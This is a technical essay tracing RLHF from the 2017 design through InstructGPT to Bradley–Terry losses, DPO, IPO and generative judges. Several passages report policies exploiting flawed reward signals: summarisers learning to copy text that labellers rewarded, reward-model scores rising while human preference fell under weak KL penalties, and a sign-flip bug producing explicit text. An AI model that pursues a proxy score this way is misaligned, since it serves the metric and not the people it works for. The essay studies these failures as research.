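An Atari agent acts thousands of times in a game, and each action affects what appears on the screen next. In the three language-model papers, the system picks a prompt at random, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends. The next prompt has nothing to do with the last answer. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment. More precisely, it is close to a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees some information before choosing an arm, and its choice has no effect on what it sees next. Here the information is the prompt, and each possible answer is an arm. Liu, Shi and Sun write the goal as

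maximise E[r(x, y)]

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r is the reward model.

With text, the reward model no longer had to add up rewards over the steps of a clip, as it did in the 2017 design. Labellers read each summary from beginning to end, so the model could give the whole text a single score. Labellers also no longer had to compare clips that began in different states, because two answers to the same prompt have the same starting point.

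The simplification is only partial, because temporal credit assignment is still a problem for the learning algorithm, though no longer for the labellers or the reward model. All three papers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the 2020 version, each token is a time step and the reward arrives only after the last one, so the algorithm has to work out which tokens contributed to it. A second network helps by estimating the final score from an unfinished answer. The bandit assumption would also fit a conversation less well, since each answer influences what the user types next.

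The guarantees for dueling bandits do not automatically carry over to language models, even though the problems are similar. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of 24 tokens, the length used in the style tasks. If each continuation is an arm, a regret bound that grows in proportion to the number of arms would be useless.

### From the best of four to rankings of nine

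Ziegler and colleagues first asked labellers to rate texts from 1 to 10. The scores drifted as the model improved, and once most were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks by always giving one of those numbers. The researchers then asked labellers to pick the best of four texts instead, so that reading a prompt once let them judge more texts.

They fitted the reward model with the loss

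loss = −ln [exp(r(x, y_b)) / Σᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ))]

where y_b is the chosen text and the sum runs over all four. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign.) If one text scores 1 and the others score 0, its predicted chance of winning is e / (e + 3), or about 48%. This is Luce's choice rule, with strengths equal to the exponentials of the scores, and with two options it would be the Bradley–Terry model. It also brings in Luce's axiom, which fails when some of the options are nearly identical. That could easily happen here, because during training all four texts usually came from the same model.

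Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairs, a change that Lambert and colleagues also note in their history of the method. The loss became the ordinary Bradley–Terry one:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred summary and y_l is the other. Labellers rated each pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was, but the loss used only which summary they preferred. Low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate.

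For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, because this produced comparisons faster. Choosing between two answers has two possible outcomes, and choosing the best of four has four. Ranking four answers has 24 possible outcomes, and ranking nine has 362,880, so a labeller can give far more information after reading the prompt once.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't fit a model of whole rankings, such as Plackett–Luce. They split each ranking of K answers into all its K(K−1)/2 pairs. If a labeller ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D, the pairs are A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The loss for the prompt is the average Bradley–Terry loss over these pairs:

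loss = −[2 / (K(K−1))] Σ ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

At first, the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each of a prompt's K answers appears in K−1 pairs, so with nine answers the model could update eight times on the same text in one pass. This made it easier for the model to memorise the text instead of learning what made it good.

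Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The network scores each of the nine answers once, and the average loss over all 36 pairs is used for one update. This takes much less computing, and they report that it greatly improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine answers (36 pairs) from counting six times as much as a prompt with four answers (six pairs).

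Keeping the pairs together doesn't make them independent, though, and the loss still differs from the Plackett–Luce loss. Theorists have since analysed the drawbacks of splitting rankings into pairs.

Splitting rankings into pairs also makes the size of the InstructGPT dataset easy to misread. The 33,000 figure is the number of prompts. If each prompt received one ranking, there would be between 198,000 and 1.19 million pairs.

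### From continuous labelling to batches

In its main summarization experiments, the 2019 team kept the 2017 practice of collecting labels while the policy trained. They fitted a reward model to an initial set of labels, started reinforcement learning, and then refitted the reward model 19 times, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. As in 2017, labelling was fastest at the start. The schedule called for three quarters of the labels by halfway through the run, and the system paused if the labellers fell behind.

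Ziegler and colleagues also tried an offline version, in which people judged only texts from the original model, before any reinforcement learning. For the style tasks, this made no noticeable difference. For summaries, judges preferred the model with continuous labelling on 65% of news articles and on either 64% or 71% of Reddit posts (the paper gives both figures). This fits the 2017 experiments, where a reward model trained only on early behaviour had worked badly. But the evidence is noisy, because results varied considerably between training runs and repeating runs with human labels was expensive. On Reddit, a model trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 on only 40% of posts, and it's hard to see why more labels would make a model worse.

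The researchers nevertheless gave up continuous labelling for practical reasons. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all ran as one system, so a bug in any part could ruin the whole run, and it was hard to improve one part at a time. Quality control was even harder because, by the time they identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

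The models trained with 60,000 labels were what the researchers call "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, while skipping greetings and other preamble. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. However, they liked summaries that simply copied the first three sentences of the text even better.

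Copying did make summaries more accurate. In samples of 30 from each dataset, the researchers judged 26 and 29 of the copied summaries to be accurate, compared with six from the original model on each. But this doesn't explain why labellers preferred copied sentences to summaries by human writers. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and labellers could quickly check whether a sentence appeared in the source. The researchers suspected that some labellers had relied on this shortcut, but they didn't notice it during the run. The reward model therefore learned the labellers' preference for copying, which the researchers hadn't wanted.

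Stiennon and colleagues therefore alternated between two stages. They sent labellers a large batch of comparisons, then retrained the reward model on all the data collected so far, trained new policies against it, and included some of the new policies' summaries in later batches. They also worked much more closely with the labellers. New labellers went through paid training, in which they sometimes saw immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers also wrote down what they understood from each summary before reading the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. To check whether standards were drifting, the researchers included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and a human one in most batches and tracked whether the preference rate changed.

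The paper lists where the training comparisons came from. Its four generations of reward models used about 10,800, 41,900, 47,100 and 64,700 labels. Adding up the entries for the last generation shows that fewer than a quarter of the comparisons included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest involved only human summaries, summaries from supervised models, and "best-of-N" summaries, each chosen by the reward model from up to 512 samples. InstructGPT followed a similar pattern. Ouyang and colleagues write that labelling and policy training can alternate indefinitely, but that most of their comparisons came from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO.

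### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

All three papers subtract a penalty from the reward model's score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a fixed reference model. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The full objective is therefore

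maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The 2017 system had no penalty for diverging from a reference model. Ziegler and colleagues added one in 2019, taking the idea from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Their reference was the language model from which reinforcement learning started. In 2020 and 2022, the reference was the model after supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the policy generates a summary of 40 tokens, each 20% more probable than under the reference model. The logarithm of the ratio is 40 × ln 1.2, or about 7.3. With β = 0.05, the value in the main 2020 runs, the penalty is about 0.36. A lead of 0.36 in a Bradley–Terry score means winning 59% of comparisons. So the policy should favour this summary over one whose probability hasn't changed only if the reward model predicts that people will prefer it at least 59% of the time.

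The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check how close their training came to it:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose there are only two possible answers, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the reward model scores the less likely one 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, that answer's probability rises from 10% to 45%. With β = 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. The smaller β is, the more the reward model's scores override the reference model's probabilities.

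The penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's scores for very different text may be worthless. The penalty also discourages the policy from giving the same answer every time. In the 2019 style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty, the model produced strings of words such as "easily easily easily!"

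A bug showed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty. It reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would probably have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty in the code, so the model still stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write fluent text of that kind, whatever the prompt.

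Stiennon and colleagues tested the penalty by training policies against the same reward model with different values of β. People preferred the summaries from policies trained with a strong penalty to those from the supervised model. As the penalty became weaker, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people liked the summaries less. With the weakest penalties, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower.

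For InstructGPT, the penalty wasn't enough. Training with PPO made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Raising β lowered the reward a great deal and never fully restored the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues instead mixed in updates that make ordinary pretraining text more probable, which adds a third term to the objective:

γ E[ln π(z)]

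where z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight. This reduced the losses on all the tests, although the model still trailed GPT-3 on some of them. Labellers liked its answers about as much with the extra term as without it.

### How often people agreed, and what they preferred

In the 2019 experiments, two of the researchers chose the same text out of four about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Researchers and hired labellers agreed only 38% to 46% of the time. For the 2020 dataset, where guessing would give 50%, labellers agreed with each other on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and most of their comparisons also had only one label.

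These rates limit how accurate a reward model can be. If every pair is equally hard and labellers differ only by chance, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that each labeller picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time, so a perfect reward model would predict about 84% of individual choices. If instead some pairs are obvious to everyone and the rest are coin tosses, the limit is about 73%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices made by labellers in the group left out. These accuracies might be close to the limit or more than ten percentage points below it, depending on how the disagreements are spread over the pairs.

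People's preferences between the finished models were clearer. For the 2019 style tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough to train the model. Judges preferred the trained model to the original on 88% of prompts for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. They also preferred it to a model trained to score well on an automatic sentiment classifier 77% of the time, so human judgments had captured something the classifier missed.

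In 2020, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points, but people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. It's less certain that comparisons were the best use of the labellers' time. The dataset took thousands of hours of labelling, and the researchers couldn't put the same effort into collecting good example summaries to test how well imitation alone would work. Larger models, better-trained labellers and labelling in batches could all have contributed to the improvement over 2019.

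Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. A second group of labellers, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned the first group's quirks.

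The comparison with GPT-3 measures the whole procedure, however, including supervised training on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Models trained on the example answers alone came between GPT-3 and InstructGPT in the labellers' preferences, so reinforcement learning deserves only part of the credit. Even so, the gain was cheap. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 that it took to train GPT-3. (One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

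### What became of the 2017 components

The language-model papers still fitted a reward model to people's choices and trained a policy against it, but they changed or dropped much of the rest of the method. Christiano and colleagues had averaged three reward models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten versions of a reward model from different random starting points, but kept only the one that did best on held-out comparisons. They could have averaged the versions they had already trained, so the compute needed for training can't fully explain why they used only one, although running several large models at every step of reinforcement learning would also have taken more compute.

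Later work also stopped choosing queries by disagreement, which had given mixed results in the 2017 tests. Ziegler and colleagues drew prompts and texts at random, though they noted that batches would suit active learning and cited several methods for choosing which examples to label. But a year later, Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time".

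It is harder to tell whether the random-answer term, which accounts for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, was dropped. None of the three printed losses includes it, but neither does the main formula in the 2017 paper. Christiano and colleagues mention it only in a list of adjustments below that formula, so its absence from a printed loss is weak evidence that the code left it out.

In the table, "dropped" means that the paper describes something else in the component's place. "Not reported" means that the paper doesn't mention the component, though the researchers may still have used it. For InstructGPT, "not reported" refers only to the main text.

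| 2017 component | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry likelihood | Changed: choice among four | Kept | Kept, on pairs split from rankings |
| Rewards summed over time steps | Dropped: one score per text | Dropped: one score per summary | Dropped: one score per answer |
| Ensemble of three reward models | Dropped: one reward model | Dropped: best of 3 to 10 versions | Dropped: one reward model |
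| Queries chosen by disagreement | Dropped: random samples | Dropped: no systematic plan | Not reported |
| 10% random-answer term | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Continuous labelling | Kept for the main summarization runs | Changed: large batches | Changed: separate stages, mostly with answers from supervised models |

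## Why did the Bradley–Terry likelihood last, and where is it used now?

By the time of InstructGPT, OpenAI had changed or dropped most of the 2017 method, but it still fitted its reward model with the Bradley–Terry likelihood. There are three plausible explanations for why the likelihood lasted. It gives a one-line loss that suits neural network training. It uses comparisons, so annotators don't need a common rating scale. Researchers also built later methods on it, above all direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each explanation is partly right, but rival formulas share most of these advantages.

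### A loss that suits gradient training

Let d be the score of the preferred reply minus the score of the other. The loss is −ln σ(d), and its slope is

−(1 − σ(d))

The size of the slope of the loss is the probability that the reward model gave to the response the annotator rejected. It is 0.1 if the model gave the annotator's choice a 90% chance, and 0.8 if the model gave it only a 20% chance. A larger slope changes the scores of the two responses more, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong, without anyone having to select them.

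The loss also requires few changes to an existing language model. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, developers usually take a pretrained model, replace its final output layer with one that produces a single number, and train the whole network on small batches of pairs.

Thurstone's normal curve would work with the same network, but bad labels would have a larger effect. If a labeler carelessly picks an option that the network scores 10 points below the other, the logistic loss is about 10. The normal curve, scaled to match the logistic one as closely as possible, gives a loss of about 20, which grows roughly with the square of the score gap. The hinge loss from older preference-based reinforcement learning grows linearly, as the logistic loss does, so tolerance of bad labels is a reason to prefer the logistic curve to the normal one but not to the hinge loss.

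Direct tests of rival losses are more informative. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several loss functions for reward models and found that Bradley–Terry gave the best balance across the four categories of the RewardBench benchmark (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). The larger of its two models, with 27 billion parameters, ranked first on RewardBench after training on only 80,000 preference pairs. These results come from one dataset and one benchmark, and a much larger study from the same year, described below, favoured a different loss.

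### Comparisons without a shared scale

Suppose a generous annotator adds 2 points to every reply she rates. If she rates one reply and a stricter colleague rates another, her extra points distort the result. If she compares the two replies herself, the extra points cancel. Annotators may still value different things, or vary in how well they notice small differences, and comparisons don't remove those differences.

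Comparisons have this advantage whether they are fitted with the logistic curve, Thurstone's model or the hinge loss, so it explains why developers collect them but not why they choose the logistic curve.

Annotators can also say how much better one reply is. Lambert reports that developers most commonly discard this information and keep only which reply won. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its annotators could call a reply significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"), and the reward model's loss took account of their answer:

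loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin m is larger for stronger preferences. In Lambert's example, an annotator gives the two replies 5 and 2 points out of 5, so m = 3. Suppose the reward model scores the better reply 3 points higher. The plain loss would be about 0.05, and training would hardly change the scores. Adding the margin raises the loss to 0.69, which is what the plain loss would be if the two scores were tied, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

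The margin also changes what the formula means. If two replies have equal scores and m = 3, the formula gives each a 4.7% chance of winning. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model of ties has the same form and treats the remaining 90% or so as the probability of a tie. In Llama 2, though, the margin depended on the annotator's answer, so the loss is no longer the likelihood of a simple choice between two replies.

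*Llama 2* (2023) reports that the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference in quality, and that a larger margin helped more on those pairs but also pushed the scores towards two extremes. *UltraFeedback* (2023), a dataset of AI-generated ratings, came with a reward model whose loss used the difference between the two ratings as the margin. But Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, its benefit diminished with scale. Meta's return to the plain formula after using a loss that included the strength of preferences supports the view that simplicity helped the formula last.

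### How direct preference optimization uses the formula

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is expensive and often unstable. It requires several language models at once, and the policy has to keep generating new text during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip this stage. They started from the same objective as InstructGPT's predecessors:

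maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The previous section gave the best policy for this objective up to a constant of proportionality. With the constant included, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over every possible reply y. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

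r(x, y) = β ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β ln Z(x)

This equation also shows why π* is the best policy. Substituting it into the objective, for a single prompt, gives

β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise.

The difficulty is Z(x). Even for a continuation of 24 tokens, it is a sum over about 10¹¹³ texts. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. The term β ln Z(x) is the same for both replies, so it cancels:

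r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β ln[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

Rafailov and colleagues put this difference into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and replaced π* with π, the policy they were training. The DPO loss is therefore

loss = −ln σ(β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

Every term in it is easy to compute, because a language model can report the probability of any given text.

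The two-answer example from the previous section can serve as a check. The reference model gave the answers probabilities of 90% and 10%, the less likely answer scored 1 point higher, and β was 0.5. The best policy gave the less likely answer a probability of 45%. Its log-ratio is ln(0.45 / 0.10), or about 1.51, and multiplying by β gives about 0.75. The same calculation for the other answer gives about −0.25. The difference is 1 point, the same as in the original rewards. If those rewards are 1 and 0, both results are lower by about 0.25, which is β ln Z(x).

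The language model thus also serves as a reward model, scoring each response by β times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to this form loses nothing important. If two reward functions differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, comparisons cannot distinguish them, and both have the same best policy. Under mild assumptions, each family of such functions includes one that can be written in this form.

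DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, weighting each pair by the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of one half because the policy initially equals the reference model. The weight then falls for pairs the model has learned. When the researchers removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

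"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with PPO, and it matched or improved the quality of summaries and single replies in a dialogue. It needed neither a separate reward model nor text sampled from the model during training.

DPO came a year after InstructGPT, so it can't explain why the likelihood survived up to 2022. The cancellation works for any model in which choices depend only on the difference between two rewards, including Thurstone's, so it doesn't require the logistic curve. Rafailov and colleagues also derived a version for the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. DPO did give researchers a second use for the familiar logistic loss, and others then modified DPO. One variant, SimPO, drops the reference model and scores a reply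 by its average log-probability, so that length alone doesn't raise the score. *SLIME* (2026) explains that SimPO also adds a target margin to the Bradley–Terry objective. This margin resembles Llama 2's but doesn't depend on how strongly an annotator preferred the reply.

### When preferences are nearly certain

The logistic curve never reaches 100%, so the Bradley–Terry model can match a unanimous preference for one reply only with an infinite gap between the two replies' scores. The best policy then gives the losing reply a probability of zero, however strong the KL penalty is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues pointed this out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), a few months after DPO appeared.

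The problem begins before preferences become unanimous. Raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31 to the score gap, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. A policy trained on these scores gains about as much from the first change as from the second, although far fewer people would notice the first.

Small samples make this worse. If 80% of people prefer reply A, three annotators chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time, and the preference will then look certain. Most pairs in the InstructGPT dataset had a single label, so the observed preference was nearly always 0% or 100%.

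Azar and colleagues proposed a more general objective:

maximise E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from whatever produced the comparison data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)] and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. This Ψ has no upper limit. The simplest alternative, Ψ(p) = p, leaves the probability as it is, so its value can never exceed 1. The resulting method is called identity preference optimization (IPO).

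Let h be the amount by which training has moved the policy towards the preferred reply and away from the other:

h = ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

The two losses are then

DPO loss = −ln σ(βh)

IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss keeps falling as h grows. The IPO loss falls until h reaches 1/(2β) and then rises again. (Azar and colleagues write their loss for one ordering of the pair at a time; using both orderings gives this form, apart from a constant factor and an added constant.)

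The table shows how much each method's ideal policy raises the odds of reply A over reply B, relative to the reference model. The values are for β = 0.5 and a case where A and B are the only possible replies and appear equally often in the comparison data.

| Share preferring A | Bradley–Terry score gap | Odds multiplied by, RLHF or DPO | Odds multiplied by, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
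| 90% | 2.20 | 81 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 9,801 | 2.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 998,001 | 2.7 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | 2.7 |

The same β isn't equally strict in both methods, so the important difference is that the values in only one column level off.

Azar and colleagues acknowledged that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem than DPO. Infinite scores would fit unanimous data best, but a reward model never reaches them, partly because developers regularize it, as the 2017 team did by penalizing large weights. The scores therefore stay moderate, and the KL penalty remains effective. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, though stopping training early can provide some of it.

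The IPO paper proved that its loss has a single best solution, provided the comparison data cover the same replies as the reference model. Its experiments were small bandit problems. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, also cites a synthetic bandit experiment as the evidence that IPO avoids DPO's overfitting.

One objection to Azar and colleagues is that IPO solves only part of the problem. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) trained models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, then tested them on common-sense reasoning and mathematics, which those comparisons don't cover. Scores fell significantly after both DPO and IPO. The definition of h suggests why. If training makes both replies a hundred times less probable, h doesn't change, and the lost probability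 can go to any other text. IPO therefore limits the gap between two replies but doesn't keep the policy as a whole close to the reference model. The paper's own method adds a separate penalty to keep the policy close, and models trained with it kept their scores on the same tests.

### Is the correct order enough?

If the Bradley–Terry model can overstate gaps, it may be better not to estimate them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to put replies in the right order. If a developer generates three replies and keeps the one with the highest score, scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 10 and 100.

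That is true of best-of-N selection, but the size of a gap matters under a KL penalty. In the two-answer example, a lead of 1 point raised the less likely answer from 10% to 45%. A lead of 2 points would raise it to 86%, although the order of the two answers is the same.

Sun and colleagues replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with an ordinary classifier. It treats each comparison as two examples, a reply that won and a reply that lost, and learns to predict from the text alone whether a reply is a winner. The log-odds of winning serve as the reward. For the three summaries compared 90 times in an earlier section, A won 44 of its 60 comparisons, B won 30 and C won 16, which gives log-odds of 1.01, 0 and −1.01. The Bradley–Terry scores, centred on zero, are 0.69, 0 and −0.69. Both methods rank the summaries in the same order, but the gaps between the scores differ.

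The classifier ignores who the opponent was, but a player can win often by meeting weak opponents. This unfairness led Zermelo to his formula. If the pairs are chosen at random, the effect should mostly average out.

Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments to compare the losses. They used six language models (three base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and a fine-tuned version of each) and Anthropic's two prompt datasets, on helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with random errors that were more common when two replies had similar scores. The new reward models were small networks or decision trees that took a language model's numerical summary of each text as input. Sun and colleagues tested each new model by having it choose the best of 500 replies and checking how highly the simulated annotator scored its choice.

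The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry. They were ahead at every dataset size tested, from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their performance dropped less when annotators made more mistakes. The annotation error rate ranged from 5% to 38% across the experiments, and Bradley–Terry did better when it was below 10%.

Human labels are probably noisier than that. If all pairs were equally hard, the agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers would mean that each one disagreed with the majority about 16% of the time. The result is also striking because the simulated annotators' errors followed the logistic curve, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. But the study didn't train a whole language model as a reward model, as developers usually do, or use the rewards for reinforcement learning. The result is a good reason to test classifiers in those settings, but it doesn't show that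 they would do better there.

Sun and colleagues also questioned the custom of comparing only replies to the same prompt. Two replies to one prompt from the same model are often about equally good, so a comparison between them is more likely to be wrong. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their experiments, comparisons across prompts produced better reward models, and the improvement was largest when replies to the same prompt were similar.

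However, the simulated annotator had a numerical score for every reply, so it could compare a recipe with a proof as easily as it could compare two recipes. A person would need a common standard for both, and comparisons were partly meant to avoid the need for one. Ordinary DPO also couldn't use comparisons between replies to different prompts, because the prompts' different values of Z(x) don't cancel.

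### Judges that reason before they score

More recent research has tried to replace the single-number reward model with a generative judge, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The judge may read both replies and name the better one, or read them separately and score each. Researchers commonly train it with a reward of 1 when its verdict agrees with the human choice and 0 when it doesn't. This method treats the human choice as the correct answer, as in a mathematics problem, and doesn't use the Bradley–Terry likelihood.

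Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, put the likelihood back. Their judge reads one reply, writes some reasoning and then answers a question such as "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" serves as the reply's strength. The judge could have reasoned in many ways, so the strength is an average over its possible lines of reasoning, and the formula is the original ratio from 1952:

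P(A beats B) = average P(Yes for A) / [average P(Yes for A) + average P(Yes for B)]

In training, the judge writes four pieces of reasoning about each reply. Suppose the preferred reply gets "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other gets 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so the judge gives the preferred reply a 75% chance of being the human's choice. The update for this pair has a weight of 0.25, the probability given to the other reply, as in an ordinary reward model. Among the four pieces of reasoning about each reply, those that made "Yes" more probable receive more weight.

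Feng and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and with judges trained on the 0-or-1 reward. The table shows how often three judges built on the same 7-billion-parameter model predicted the human or reference choice. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. RM-R1 is a judge that other researchers released in 2025.

| Judge | Helpful and harmless replies | Following instructions | Mathematics |
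|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 62.7% | 52.2% | 55.0% |
| Trained with the 0-or-1 reward | 64.7% | 52.2% | 53.7% |
| Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization | 70.4% | 61.4% | 85.4% |

The judges trained with the 0-or-1 reward also did substantially worse than ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models, which write no reasoning. This result may overstate the weakness of such judges, because Feng and colleagues gave theirs no supervised training first and took only one verdict per comparison. They note that earlier judges depended heavily on supervised training and on majority votes among several verdicts.

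In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model scored 69.2%, 58.7% and 77.2% on the three tasks, and the new method scored 70.5%, 61.4% and 81.6%. The first improvement is small for a test of 1,000 pairs. Removing the weight for wrong predictions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 59.1%, 58.5% and 62.1%. Together with DPO's failure without the same weight, this drop is the best experimental support for the idea that the likelihood lasted because of how it behaves in training.

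### A good ranking can give the wrong frequencies

Training with the same likelihood can distort a model's estimates of how often something happens. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that assigns a probability to each of 12 possible outcomes when a robot arm pushes a cube past an object that it must not touch. In further training, a judge saw two possible outcomes and truthfully said which was closer to what had happened.

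Bradley–Terry strengths fitted to comparisons of closeness may not match the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose a cube ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, but never in the middle, and the position closer to the cube wins each comparison. "Middle" beats "left" when the cube is on the right and loses to it when the cube is on the left. Every other pair also splits its comparisons evenly, so the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three positions equal strength. Treating these strengths as probabilities gives the middle a one-third chance, even though the cube never ends up there.

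In the robot simulation, the model initially put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. After Bradley–Terry training with 64 comparisons per condition, it put 39% or 43% on them, depending on the random sample of comparisons. More comparisons didn't help, because the best fit to unlimited data would also put about 38% on such outcomes. Training on the same comparisons with a different likelihood, which took the judge's rule into account, kept the figure below 1%.

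Some of these outcomes were physically impossible accidents, so the model became too cautious. It wrongly rejected the push in about 13% of the conditions used for training, up from 1.7%. Choosing a new threshold for acceptable risk fixed this problem, but choosing it required the true outcome frequencies, which the comparisons were meant to replace. When the researchers excluded the impossible outcomes, about 29% of the probability still moved to outcomes that never occurred, but this made the robot's decisions only slightly worse on average.

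Shi and colleagues used one task, one small language model and one kind of judge. Their loss is equivalent to DPO with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every outcome the same probability, but they didn't test DPO with an ordinary reference model. A model's preference scores should not serve as estimates of risk, but the finding doesn't undermine the usual purpose of RLHF, which is to produce replies that people prefer. The trained model picked the most likely outcome nearly as often as before training.

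### What is in use in 2025 and 2026

Feng and colleagues, writing in March 2026, describe Bradley–Terry as the most commonly adopted statistical model of preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun present a reward model fitted with it as part of the standard pipeline and name DPO as the most notable alternative. Current training methods differ in how much they rely on it:

| Source of the training signal | Role of the Bradley–Terry likelihood |
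|---|---|
| A reward model that gives each reply one score | Usually the loss for fitting the reward model |
| DPO and its variants | Usually the loss for training the language model itself |
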